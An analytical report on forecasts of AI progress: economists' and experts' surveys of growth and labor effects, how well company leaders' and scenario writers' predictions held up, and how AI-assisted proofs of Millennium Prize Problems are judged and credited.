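On average, economists gave 39% to slow progress, 47% to moderate and 14% to rapid. These probabilities may already be out of date. LEAP asked a different set of economists the same question in February 2026, and their median for rapid progress was 20%, compared with 10% in the original survey. By late 2026 the best models could sometimes finish software tasks that take a person a work week, so the software part of the slow scenario looks too slow. This doesn't show whether the parts about robots are also too slow, and a panel judging the overall match in 2030 will have to weigh progress in software against progress in robotics.

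### Capable AI, ordinary growth

The economists then forecast the US economy under each scenario and made an overall forecast that took all the scenarios into account. The table gives their median forecasts for 2050. The growth rates are averages over the five years before 2050.

| Measure | Recent level | Overall forecast | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
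| Growth in output per hour | 1.9% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| Adults in the labor force | 62.6% | 58.3% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% |
| Workers' share of national income | 55.5% | 50% | 52% | 50% | 45% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% | 71.2% | 75% | 73.1% | 75% | 80% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 3.35% | 40% | 25% | 44.7% | 62% |

The economists gave a 61% probability to moderate or rapid progress in AI, yet their overall growth forecast was an ordinary 2.5%, the same as for 2030. Official forecasters, however, expect growth to slow as the population ages. Eight of the nine outside forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected for 2025 to 2029 were between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the two for the late 2040s were 1.3% and 1.6%. The economists' forecast for the 2040s was about a percentage point higher, probably in part because of AI.

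The economists were also cautious about work use, expecting AI to assist with 10.1% of work hours in 2030, compared with the LEAP experts' 18%. The measured share was 5.7% at the end of 2025, so it would have to grow 12% a year to reach the economists' forecast and 26% a year to reach LEAP's.

In the rapid-progress scenario, the study's headline forecasts for 2050 are GDP growth of around 4% and a labor force participation rate (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one) of 55%. These are medians for economists and AI specialists combined. The medians for economists alone are 3.5% and 55%. To estimate how much of the fall in participation is due to AI, Karger and colleagues compared the rapid scenario with the slow one, in which the rate is 59.2%. The difference of 4.2 points, applied to 270 million adults, is about 11 million people, which they round to 10 million.

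Economists expected unemployment of only 6% in the same scenario. The two forecasts are compatible because the unemployment rate excludes people who have stopped looking for work. A forecaster who watched only that rate could miss most of the effect.

The economists most often explained their modest growth forecasts by saying that AI would spread slowly, as electricity, cars and computers did. They also expected aging, trade wars and lower immigration to offset some of AI's benefit. Some thought the time needed to build power plants, data centers and robot factories would limit growth, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

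Baumol's cost disease is a further reason for modest forecasts. If AI makes software and legal advice very cheap but can't do much for nursing, people spend a larger share of their money on nursing, and the part of the economy AI can't improve holds back overall growth. Economists who think AI will do only a limited share of valuable tasks forecast small gains. Karger and colleagues cite Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth in the near term, while Aghion and Bunel estimate 0.5 to 1.3 points.

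Trammell and Korinek review models with a very different result, in which growth speeds up. If AI can do both production and research, extra output pays for more AI, which makes more discoveries and more output. This depends mainly on whether some essential work remains that AI can't do. The rapid scenario leaves little such work, since AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030 at no greater cost. Slow diffusion is a strong argument for ordinary growth in 2030. The argument could also hold for 2050 if AI takes as long to spread as electricity did, but that assumes very capable AI would do little to speed up its own adoption.

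Karger and colleagues suggest that the survey may have pulled forecasts toward historical values, because it displayed historical data prominently next to each question. No group's median forecast came close to the 30% annual growth that some researchers have discussed. The fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 mostly expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh every obstacle, and some doubted that US GDP would still be a meaningful figure then.

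The median forecasts also carry a lot of uncertainty. For 2050 under rapid progress, the median economist gave a 10% chance that growth would be below 1% and a 10% chance that it would be above 7%. The corresponding limits for participation were 45.5% and 61%.

### Disagreement about effects and about speed

In 2025 Cunningham argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how quickly AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this on their panel and concluded the opposite.

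Two economists' growth forecasts can differ because they disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is or about how it would affect the economy. For example, if both expect 6% growth with rapid progress and 2% otherwise, but one gives rapid progress a 40% chance and the other 10%, their overall forecasts are 3.6% and 2.4%. If both instead give rapid progress a 14% chance and expect 2.5% growth without it, but one expects 8% growth with it and the other 3%, their forecasts are about 3.3% and 2.6%.

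To separate the two in the real answers, Karger and colleagues extended LEAP's variance calculation. They fitted one probability curve to each economist's overall forecast and another to the forecast for rapid progress, then used both to calculate the implied forecast for slow or moderate progress. They then split the total variance into four parts. The results for GDP growth in 2030 are below, with each part also given as a standard deviation in percentage points of growth.

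| Source of the spread | Share of variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth, given AI's progress | 78.7% | 1.3 |
| Disagreement about growth, given AI's progress | 16.1% | 0.6 |
| Each economist's uncertainty about whether progress will be rapid | 4.9% | 0.3 |
| Disagreement about whether progress will be rapid | 0.3% | 0.1 |

Most of the spread is individual uncertainty. Nearly all the disagreement is about AI's effects on the economy. The same holds for participation in 2050, where disagreement about effects accounts for 40% of the variance and disagreement about speed for 0.2%.

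The result is real but narrower than it sounds. The last row of the table is roughly

(extra growth from rapid progress)² × (variance of the probabilities that economists give it).

The panel expects rapid progress to add only about 1 percentage point to growth in 2030, and the probabilities its members assign to rapid progress have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. Multiplying 1 point by 0.08 gives 0.08, which rounds to the 0.1 in the table. If the economists all thought that rapid progress would add 20 points, the same disagreement about speed would spread their forecasts by 1.6 points, more than their present disagreement about effects does. So disagreement about speed hardly matters in this panel, largely because its members think even rapid progress would change growth little. Cunningham could still be right about the wider debate, which includes people who expect explosive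 growth. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may lack the most extreme views, and they capped growth at 10% when they pooled the forecasts.

The calculation also combines slow and moderate progress, although economists disagreed widely about how likely each is. The middle half of them gave slow progress a probability between 17% and 60%. Some disagreement about speed is therefore counted in the row for effects. The amount is probably small, because the median growth forecast for 2030 is only 0.6 percentage points higher under moderate progress than under slow progress. It is roughly 2% of the total variance, which would still leave disagreement about effects several times larger than disagreement about speed.

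Another possible problem is that two people who accept the rapid scenario may picture different AI systems. Karger and colleagues read the written explanations and found that most of those who departed from the scenario assumed faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics.

### Economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public

The study groups AI company staff with policy researchers as "AI experts", so the next table doesn't show industry staff's views separately. The table's figures are medians for 2050, except for the chance of rapid progress, which is an average.

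| Group | Chance of rapid progress | GDP growth, overall | GDP growth, rapid | Participation, overall | Participation, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 16% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 18% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The groups' forecasts were similar except on the effects of rapid AI progress. In that scenario, AI experts expected the fastest growth and the worst results for workers, with unemployment at 8% (economists said 6%) and workers' share of national income at 40% (economists said 45%). Despite the faster growth, they expected a median household income of $95,000, $5,000 less than economists did. The AI experts disagreed among themselves much more than the groups differed from each other, with the middle half of their growth forecasts ranging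 from 3.1% to 10%.

Superforecasters mostly agreed with the economists. The main exception was the use of AI at work under rapid progress. Superforecasters expected AI to assist with 33% of work hours in 2050, while economists expected 62%. The public expected rapid progress to drive the fewest people out of the labor force of any group, yet 57% of the public supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 14% of economists, so different economic forecasts can't explain the gap in support.

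The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a later LEAP survey, from June and July 2026, that asked about growth in all advanced economies. The median expert expected 5% growth in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, more than double the recent 2%. The median expert also saw a one-in-ten chance of 10% growth or more. For developing economies, the central forecast was close to 6%, about the same as in the 2000s. Some panelists feared that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and take away poor countries' usual route out of poverty.

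LEAP's experts had already given 5% for the United States in February, so the later 5% is not a sign that experts had raised their forecasts since the economists' survey. LEAP's panel also has a smaller share of economists than that survey did, and its economists said 4% while its AI specialists said 6%.

### A profit figure as a definition of AGI

According to press reports in late 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 to define AGI as OpenAI systems able to generate about $100 billion in total profits, the most that OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled to receive. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were due to end when OpenAI reached AGI, so the companies needed a definition that lawyers could apply. In October 2025, after renegotiating, they announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. It is unconfirmed whether the profit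 figure still applies.

A profit threshold has some advantages over a test score. Profits reflect reliability and actual use, because customers don't keep paying for a system that fails at their work. Accountants can also check profits. The reported wording makes the threshold harder to check, however, because someone has to judge whether a system is "able" to generate profits it has not yet earned.

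The larger problem is that profits depend on much besides what an AI can do. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion in annualized revenue in 2026, but The Information has described both companies as burning tremendous amounts of cash. With the same AI, a company with $200 billion in yearly revenue could earn $100 billion in total profits in two years if it kept 25% of revenue, in ten years if it kept 5%, and never if it spent everything on computing. If several companies had systems that could do any job, competition might push prices too low for any of them to make much profit. Apple and Google have each earned far more than $100 billion from products that are not considered AGI.

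Profits also leave out value that users don't pay for. In its summer 2026 survey, LEAP asked how much US adults who use chatbots would need to be paid to give them up for a month. The median expert and the median superforecaster both expected an average of about $450 a month, or $5,400 a year, rising to $1,500 a month by 2030 if progress is rapid. A few heavy users probably account for much of that average. Experiments in 2019 put the figure for search engines at about $17,530 a year, although the methods differ too much for a close comparison.

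A financial threshold is a better measure of AI ability if it also limits the number of people involved. LEAP asked when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a valuation of $10 billion. That is at least $2 billion per employee, about 140 times the figure for top AI companies in 2025, and such a company would probably need very capable AI to do its work. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening by the end of 2032, compared with 2031 for the public and 2033 for superforecasters. All three groups gave only a 5% chance by the end of 2027. Even this milestone could be met without very capable AI, because a valuation reflects what investors expect a company to earn. They might value a company at $10 billion because of its famous founder, even if it had only five employees and no product.

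## Predictions by company leaders, scenario writers and individual forecasters

Survey respondents all answer the same question with a number, but company leaders choose the subject and wording of their predictions. Readers often have to guess what would count as such a prediction coming true. Leaders see unreleased models and decide what to build next, so their predictions can contain information that survey respondents lack. They also need investors, customers and recruits to believe in fast progress, and readers have to allow for that interest.

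### Discoveries in mathematics

In January 2025, Demis Hassabis said that DeepMind was a year to a year and a half from solving a Millennium Prize Problem, apparently in an interview with the German newspaper *Die Zeit*. A small prediction market on Manifold, *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?*, links to the interview. In March 2026, the market's probability that DeepMind's team would publish a solution by the end of the year was 13%.

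The traders were right to doubt the team. According to Brown University (2026), its mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano was still looking for a solution in late August. The team was using neural networks with the laws of fluid motion built in, and had so far applied them only to simpler equations in one or two dimensions. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI announced a solution on September 8. Hassabis was wrong about who would solve the problem, but his date for an AI solution was only about two months too early.

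Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said in an interview published on July 17, 2025 that he thought it likely we would see "world class mathematicians emerge in the next one year that are AI based" (transcript in The Singju Post, *What Artificial Superintelligence Will Actually Look Like*, 2025). He argued that mathematics and programming have a limited language and need no data from the outside world, so an AI can practice them for as long as it has electricity.

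Within days, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis called this "pure fantasy" in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (Marcus, 2025). By their account, AI had proved only one theorem of even middling importance on its own, the Robbins conjecture in 1996. They didn't expect a tie for 27th place in a contest for school students to change that immediately.

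On July 19, 2026, a year and two days after the interview appeared, an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. Mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning (Fortune, 2026). Hundreds more open problems had been solved by October. Schmidt's date was therefore very good if a world-class mathematician is someone who solves problems that the best mathematicians cannot. The case for his date is weaker if the job also includes choosing which problems matter and explaining the answers. Marcus and Davis described the record correctly, but it consisted of much older programs and was weak evidence about systems that had just reached gold-medal standard.

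More cautious skeptics did better. Willison quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who asked in July 2025 whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not," because research takes months or years while Olympiad contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem. But Litt added that some or all of the obstacles might soon disappear. A proof found with AI followed in November 2026. Litt's answer was reasonable given the evidence at the time, but it gave readers no reason to expect the proof.

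OpenAI expected slower progress than it went on to make in mathematics. "In 2026, we expect AI to be capable of making very small discoveries," it wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* (November 6, 2025). It was "pretty confident" of systems that could make "more significant discoveries" in 2028 and beyond. Ten months later, OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes solution, a significant discovery. Its prediction for mathematics was therefore at least 15 months too slow, which shows that commercial interest doesn't always make a company's forecasts too optimistic. The forecast may still turn out about right for biology or materials science.

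### OpenAI's research intern

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set two goals in a livestream in October 2025. He said "we think it is plausible" that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (Engadget, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026). Altman preferred this kind of goal to an AGI date. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* (2025) reports that OpenAI would define what an automated researcher means "rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI".

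On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Much of the published evidence is about how heavily OpenAI's researchers use agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the research organization ran 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. Fewer people were asking colleagues for technical help. These figures are good evidence that the agents are useful, but weaker evidence about what an agent can do by itself, because a researcher can run many agents and discard most of their work.

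The success rates are more relevant. They generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. That is compatible with OpenAI's definition, since an intern works "under human direction". It would not meet a stricter definition that required the system to finish a three-day task without help. Naam's 16-minute time horizon for real research work inside OpenAI suggests that the system would often fail at such tasks.

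Altman had also described the intern as running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs (the chips that run AI models), but the September definition doesn't mention scale. OpenAI probably did build something that deserves to be called an intern. But the same company set the goal, built the system, defined success and did the measuring, so the announcement is poor evidence of OpenAI's skill at forecasting. A company can also assign more people and computers to a goal when it falls behind schedule, which an outside forecaster can't do.

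### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

Anthropic made the boldest official prediction when it told the White House science office in March 2025 that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had used the term "powerful AI" in an essay to describe a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and works independently on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. Its developer could run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed.

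*What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an essay from about November 2025 by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, turns this description into three abilities that an observer could check. Powerful AI should be able to do all or virtually all AI research and development. For most companies or laboratories in most relevant sciences, it should be able to take over the research that people can do remotely. It should also be able to automate the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs, though perhaps not all at once, because there may not be enough computers. Redwood Research will count the prediction as false if AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027. It put the chance that the prediction comes true at about 6%.

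Redwood Research also worked backward from powerful AI in March 2027 to what should happen on the way, assuming fairly smooth progress:

| Date | Speed of research engineers, compared with no AI | What AI can do inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Usually completes tasks that take two weeks |
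| September 2026 | About 5 times | Usually completes tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | Much higher | Does virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | Much higher | Does virtually all AI research and development |

Estimates differ on whether reality kept up with the middle column. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 4 times, ahead of that column's path. Outside estimates are much lower. AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, collected several in August. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, guessed 2 times for coding. Ryan Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7 times for AI research labor as a whole, and a METR study had found between 1.04 and 1.2 times. METR thought its figure was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it.

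AI is well behind the path in the last column, which is easier to judge. In METR's November results, the best models had a time horizon of roughly a work week. Redwood Research's rule of thumb is to halve METR's figure for engineering tasks inside a company, which gives about 20 hours, compared with many months on the path. But Redwood Research's own forecast was too low. It extended METR's trend to 16 hours at a 50% success rate by the end of 2026, less than half of what METR seems to have measured.

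As of December 2026, the forecast period has not ended, and Anthropic could be right about mathematics and wrong about most other things on the list. The forecast is hard to score partly because Anthropic never gave a probability. "We expect" sounds like more than 50%, but other statements by the company and Amodei use words like "could". Redwood Research settled on about 50%. If powerful AI has not arrived by July 2027, a forecast of 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 and a forecast of 6% has 0.004. If it has arrived, the scores are 0.25 and 0.88. Our trust in Anthropic's judgment should therefore fall a little if the forecast fails and rise a lot if it succeeds.

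In an earlier prediction, from March 2025, Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months and thought it might be writing practically all code within a year. Redwood Research judged in the fall that the 90% prediction had not come true, though it called the situation somewhat complicated. At Anthropic, AI was probably writing most of the code that engineers kept, and a larger share of single-use scripts.

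Lines of code are also a poor measure of what Amodei's listeners cared about. Some Anthropic staff who used AI this heavily reported working only 20% to 40% faster. Even when AI writes nearly every line, people can still spend most of their day deciding what to write, checking it and debugging it.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, tells a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over AI research. Its dates and numbers make it much easier to check against events than a phrase like "powerful AI".

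The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, as Todd notes. It had grown from $9 billion in seven months, and at that rate it passed $38 billion in early June. So although Anthropic's figure was 71% higher, the scenario was only about three months late.

On most other measures, progress was slower than in the scenario. In August 2026 AI Futures Project estimated that progress was at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, depending on which measures it counted and how it combined them. The group thought the scenario's section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", had held up very well. The scenario put the best Chinese models six months behind OpenBrain's, which the group judged about right because a later analysis found a gap of about seven months.

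The section on mid-2026 was less accurate. It predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects and give high priority to buying computers, but there was no sign of either. The largest numerical error was overestimating how much AI would matter to the public. The survey the group chose to measure this showed no increase. Epoch AI's respondents also overestimated public concern, so perhaps people who follow AI closely expect the public to start worrying sooner than it does.

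The writers graded their own scenario, and a critic might choose other measures. But they published their errors, and a scenario that gets the direction of most things right, with progress at three-quarters of the predicted pace, is a good forecast by the standards of this field.

The group uses the pace to update its forecasts. The next large milestone is an AI called an Automated Coder, which is so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. At 75% of the scenario's speed, this milestone arrives in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. Both dates imply that the scenario reaches it about 20 months after publication (20 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 27 months, and 20 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 33 months). At that timing, the full range of 70% to 90% gives dates from about February to September 2027.

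A separate method looks at how much AI speeds up coding. If the speed-up is 2 times, the extra speed is 1, and the group assumes that this extra part grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central guesses are that it doubles every five months and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20 times:

log₂(19 ÷ 1) × 5 months = 21 months, or about May 2028.

The same calculation gives September 2027 if it starts from the survey answer of 4 times, and May 2029 if it starts from METR's 1.2 times. The disagreement about how much AI helps today therefore changes the forecast by almost two years, and people outside the companies know surprisingly little about it.

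### A most likely path is not a median

The year in the title of *AI 2027* was at or near the mode of its writers' forecasts, meaning the single most likely year, but many readers thought the writers expected all this by then. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the project began and had moved to 2028 by publication, and the other writers' medians were later still. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one of the writers suggested thinking of the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", meaning roughly a one-in-five chance that things go at least that fast.

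The most likely year in a forecast can be well before the median year. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 17% in 2028 and 13% in 2029, with the other 45% for later years or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance that the milestone arrives by the end of that year is only 25%, so it would be unsurprising if it didn't. The median is 2029, when the cumulative probability passes 50%.

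A scenario built from the most likely event at each step also leaves out most delays. Suppose a milestone needs five steps in a row, and each has an 80% chance of finishing on time. The scenario would have every step finish on time, but the chance of that is only 0.8⁵ = 33%, and a delay in any step pushes back the milestone.

The writers accepted this drawback in return for detail. Eli Lifland, one of them, explained in AXRP's *50* (2026), an AI safety podcast episode, that a specific story is less likely to be true than a vague one, but it lets people work through what would happen. The group now also publishes medians, which have moved both earlier and later. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months.

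### Ten predictions for 2026

Ajeya Cotra also made ten predictions about what AI would do in 2026. In each of five areas, Cotra named one task with about an 80% chance of being possible by December 31 and a harder one with about a 20% chance. Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), lists their scores as of August 13. Cotra's separate forecast of METR's time horizon for 2026 looked too low by March.

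| Area | About 80% likely | By August 13 | About 20% likely | By August 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game play | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Yes | Play Slay the Spire 2 like a top player with 50 hours' practice | No |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party for about 20 | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 | Clearly not |
| Video | Make a somewhat coherent four-minute story | Close | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not yet |
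| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably | Make an excellent ten-hour text game | No |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Yes | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

AI progress in mathematics was clearly ahead of Cotra's forecast. Several AI systems got full marks at the July Olympiad, while the best systems a year earlier had failed the hardest problem. AI agents had also settled more than a dozen open research questions. Cotra at first counted the journal paper prediction as met, but several people objected that an AI couldn't explain its result well enough to write the paper alone. Cotra then called the prediction "beaten in spirit" because it had been mainly about the mathematics.

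The predictions about logistics and video were roughly on track. AI seems to have every ability needed for the birthday party, but nobody has documented one. Perhaps a determined parent could make it work, but with more setup and expense than a party would justify. Cotra is surer that AI can't yet handle the wedding, because many people would pay for such a service and the first one would be news. A hundred guests and a dozen vendors also leave a lot of room for errors of judgment, which agents still make.

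If the probabilities were right, about five of the ten tasks should be possible by the end of the year (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2). Four were possible by mid-August, counting the visual novel and the journal paper. If no others became possible by December 31, the ten predictions would average a Brier score of 0.22. If the party and the four-minute video also became possible, the average would be 0.10. A forecaster whose 80% and 20% probabilities are exactly right averages 0.16 in the long run, so either result is compatible with good calibration.

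Cotra's impression is that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted. It is based on ten tasks, and most of the clear evidence comes from games and mathematics. Cotra chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI. Two AI models helped with the scoring and disagreed about both the party and the video. But unlike the leaders, Cotra gave probabilities in January and then published the results, including the awkward ones. When the predictions were made, several people whose views Cotra respects thought they were too optimistic.

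### Todd's ranking and his six-month rule

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd compared how well different groups had predicted AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, as did Todd, who had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027. Company leaders were mostly the only group that expected too much, and they were off by only a little. Todd's rule is that what leaders said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months. *AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts.

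The statements with dates make it possible to test the rule, at least roughly:

| Prediction | Expected wait | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt: AI mathematicians of world class | 12 months | About 12 months |
| Hassabis: a Millennium Prize Problem | 12 to 18 months | 20 months, at another company |
| Altman: a research intern | 11 months | 10 months, by OpenAI's own measure |
| OpenAI: "more significant" discoveries | At least 26 months | 10 months, in mathematics |
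| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | 3 to 6 months | More than 6 months |
| Schmidt: AI replaces most programmers | 12 months | Not yet, after well over 12 months |

The rule does fairly well on mathematics and research. Its worst failure there is OpenAI's prediction about discoveries, which came true much sooner than the company expected. It does worse on jobs. Straight Arrow News' *Former Google CEO predicts AI will replace most programmers in a year* reports Schmidt's claim from the spring of 2025, and there is no sign in the employment figures that it has come true. Replacing programmers requires thousands of employers to reorganize their work, and leaders of AI companies have no special knowledge of how fast that will happen.

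Company leaders have a much worse record on a less favourable selection of predictions. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), an anonymous scorecard, had settled five predictions by August 2026 and counted only the Olympiad gold medal as correct. The misses included Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The scorecard collects the "loudest" predictions, so it probably overrepresents exaggerated ones, and the verdict on Altman is debatable because many programmers did start working with agents in 2025. But Todd's six predictions were chosen no more systematically, and samples this small and selective can support either view of company leaders.

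Todd's ranking may reflect general optimism rather than a better understanding of AI. Company leaders expected the most from AI, followed by experts, then superforecasters and the public. When progress beats almost everyone's forecast, the groups that expected the most will look the most accurate, even if they are always optimistic. In the XPT, similar optimism made the experts less accurate on climate technology. Eighteen months of fast progress is not enough evidence to distinguish between the two explanations.

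How inaccurate the outsiders look also depends on the period examined. Epoch AI found that the median one-year forecasts for benchmarks at the end of 2025 were mostly close, with one large underestimate. Forecasters did much worse on mathematics in 2026, and several of the most striking misses in Todd's comparison are in that field.

Even if the rule is right, it is much less useful for distant predictions. Anthropic predicted "early 2027" about two years ahead, and multiplying two years by one to three gives any date from early 2027 to early 2031. Schmidt suggested a narrower correction in the July 2025 interview, saying that the timelines people in San Francisco give for superintelligence are probably off by a factor of one and a half to two. The same correction would move Anthropic's prediction for powerful AI to between early 2028 and early 2029.

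## Deciding whether an AI has made a discovery

By the end of November 2026, AI had settled two of the six open Millennium Prize Problems and half of a third problem. Several forecasting questions were about exactly this event, yet hardly any of them had a clear answer in early December. Computers have checked the proofs line by line, but correctness is only one of four tests that a question about an AI "discovery" can contain. The others are whether the result is new, whether it is important, and how much of the work the AI did by itself (its autonomy). Question writers word these tests differently and choose different judges, some of whom take years to decide.

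### The Clay Institute's rules

Some question writers leave the verdict to the Clay Mathematics Institute. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), a text dated September 2018, a solution must meet three conditions before the institute will examine it:

- A "Qualifying Outlet" has published it, which normally means a refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute.
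- At least two years have passed since then.
- Mathematicians around the world generally accept it.

A qualifying outlet needs a named editorial board and a refereeing process in which experts in the field verify the paper. The institute can relax these requirements if specialists advise it that a published solution is probably correct. It may consider independent articles, conferences and awards as evidence of general acceptance. If it then decides that the solution deserves a closer look, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them specialists.

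The Clay Mathematics Institute does not accept direct submissions or requests to recognize a proof, so nobody can hurry its decision. It keeps its deliberations secret for 50 years and does not explain its refusals. Forecasters whose question depends on Clay can expect a careful verdict but cannot predict when it will come.

### What the two-year wait did to one forecast

Dan Mayland told the Forecasting Research Institute that when he answered LEAP's Millennium Prize question, he counted a problem as solved only once the Clay Mathematics Institute had accepted the solution. On that reading, a "yes" for 2027 would require a solution to be published before the end of 2025 and approved almost immediately after Clay's two-year waiting period. He gave probabilities of 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

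Because of the wait, a solution must be published two years before each deadline. A 40% chance of recognition by 2030 therefore requires at least a 40% chance that a solution is published by the end of 2028. If Clay had only a 50% chance of acting in time on a solution published by then, the chance of publication would have to be 80%. Mayland did not make this calculation in the interview. Demis Hassabis's statement about DeepMind's progress influenced his forecast most, and Mayland thought he was more likely to be underestimating AI than overestimating it.

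The experts' median forecast for 2027 was 10%, five times Mayland's, probably because many of them overlooked or ignored the rule. Their median for 2030 was only half of Mayland's, and he suggested that the detailed conditions might be lowering it.

AI can also meet LEAP's criteria by "substantially assisting" with a solution. Its help qualifies if five mathematicians who specialize in the problem's field would agree that the AI-assisted part is "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI".

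### Navier–Stokes and the argument over credit

The Navier–Stokes problem is to determine whether smooth fluid flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, where the velocity grows without bound in a finite time. Under Clay's rules, either answer could count as a solution.

*AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the idea behind the recent work came from the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Clay's official version of the equations includes a term for an outside force acting on the fluid. Most experts leave it out because they assume that a singularity would form with or without it. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa realized that this term might be enough to cause a singularity.

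About a year before the proof, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University took up their approach with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. They heavily used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. On August 15, 2026, they found a singularity in the Euler equations, a simpler version for fluids without friction. The proof checker Lean verified their argument, but the AI-written explanation in English was barely readable, so they began rewriting it as papers that people could follow.

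OpenAI heard a rumor that two Millennium Prize Problems had been solved. On September 1, it started a new internal model on all the unsolved ones, along with a few other important problems. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account that the agents reached a solution on September 5, about 88 hours after the start, and that GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put the proof into Lean and verify it. Quanta Magazine reports that there were 10,000 agents. OpenAI announced the result on September 8.

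Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on the drafts that he and Alpöge had been entering into Codex. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release, and that the two proofs differ significantly. But it wrote that, "while unlikely", it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Buckmaster also alleged that an OpenAI researcher had pushed to keep Alpöge off a possible joint paper because he worked for a competitor. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) reports that the people involved give different accounts of these private conversations. The same week, 25 Fields Medal winners signed a declaration warning that competition among AI companies could damage mathematics.

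The dispute bears on how independent the AI's work was, not on whether the proof is correct. Even on OpenAI's account, the company had learned from the rumor that problems of this kind were within reach of current models. Willison compares this to computer security, where a rumor of a flaw can now be enough for someone to find it using agents. But the rumor was much less help than a mathematical idea would have been, and OpenAI did not know which problem to attack, so it tried them all.

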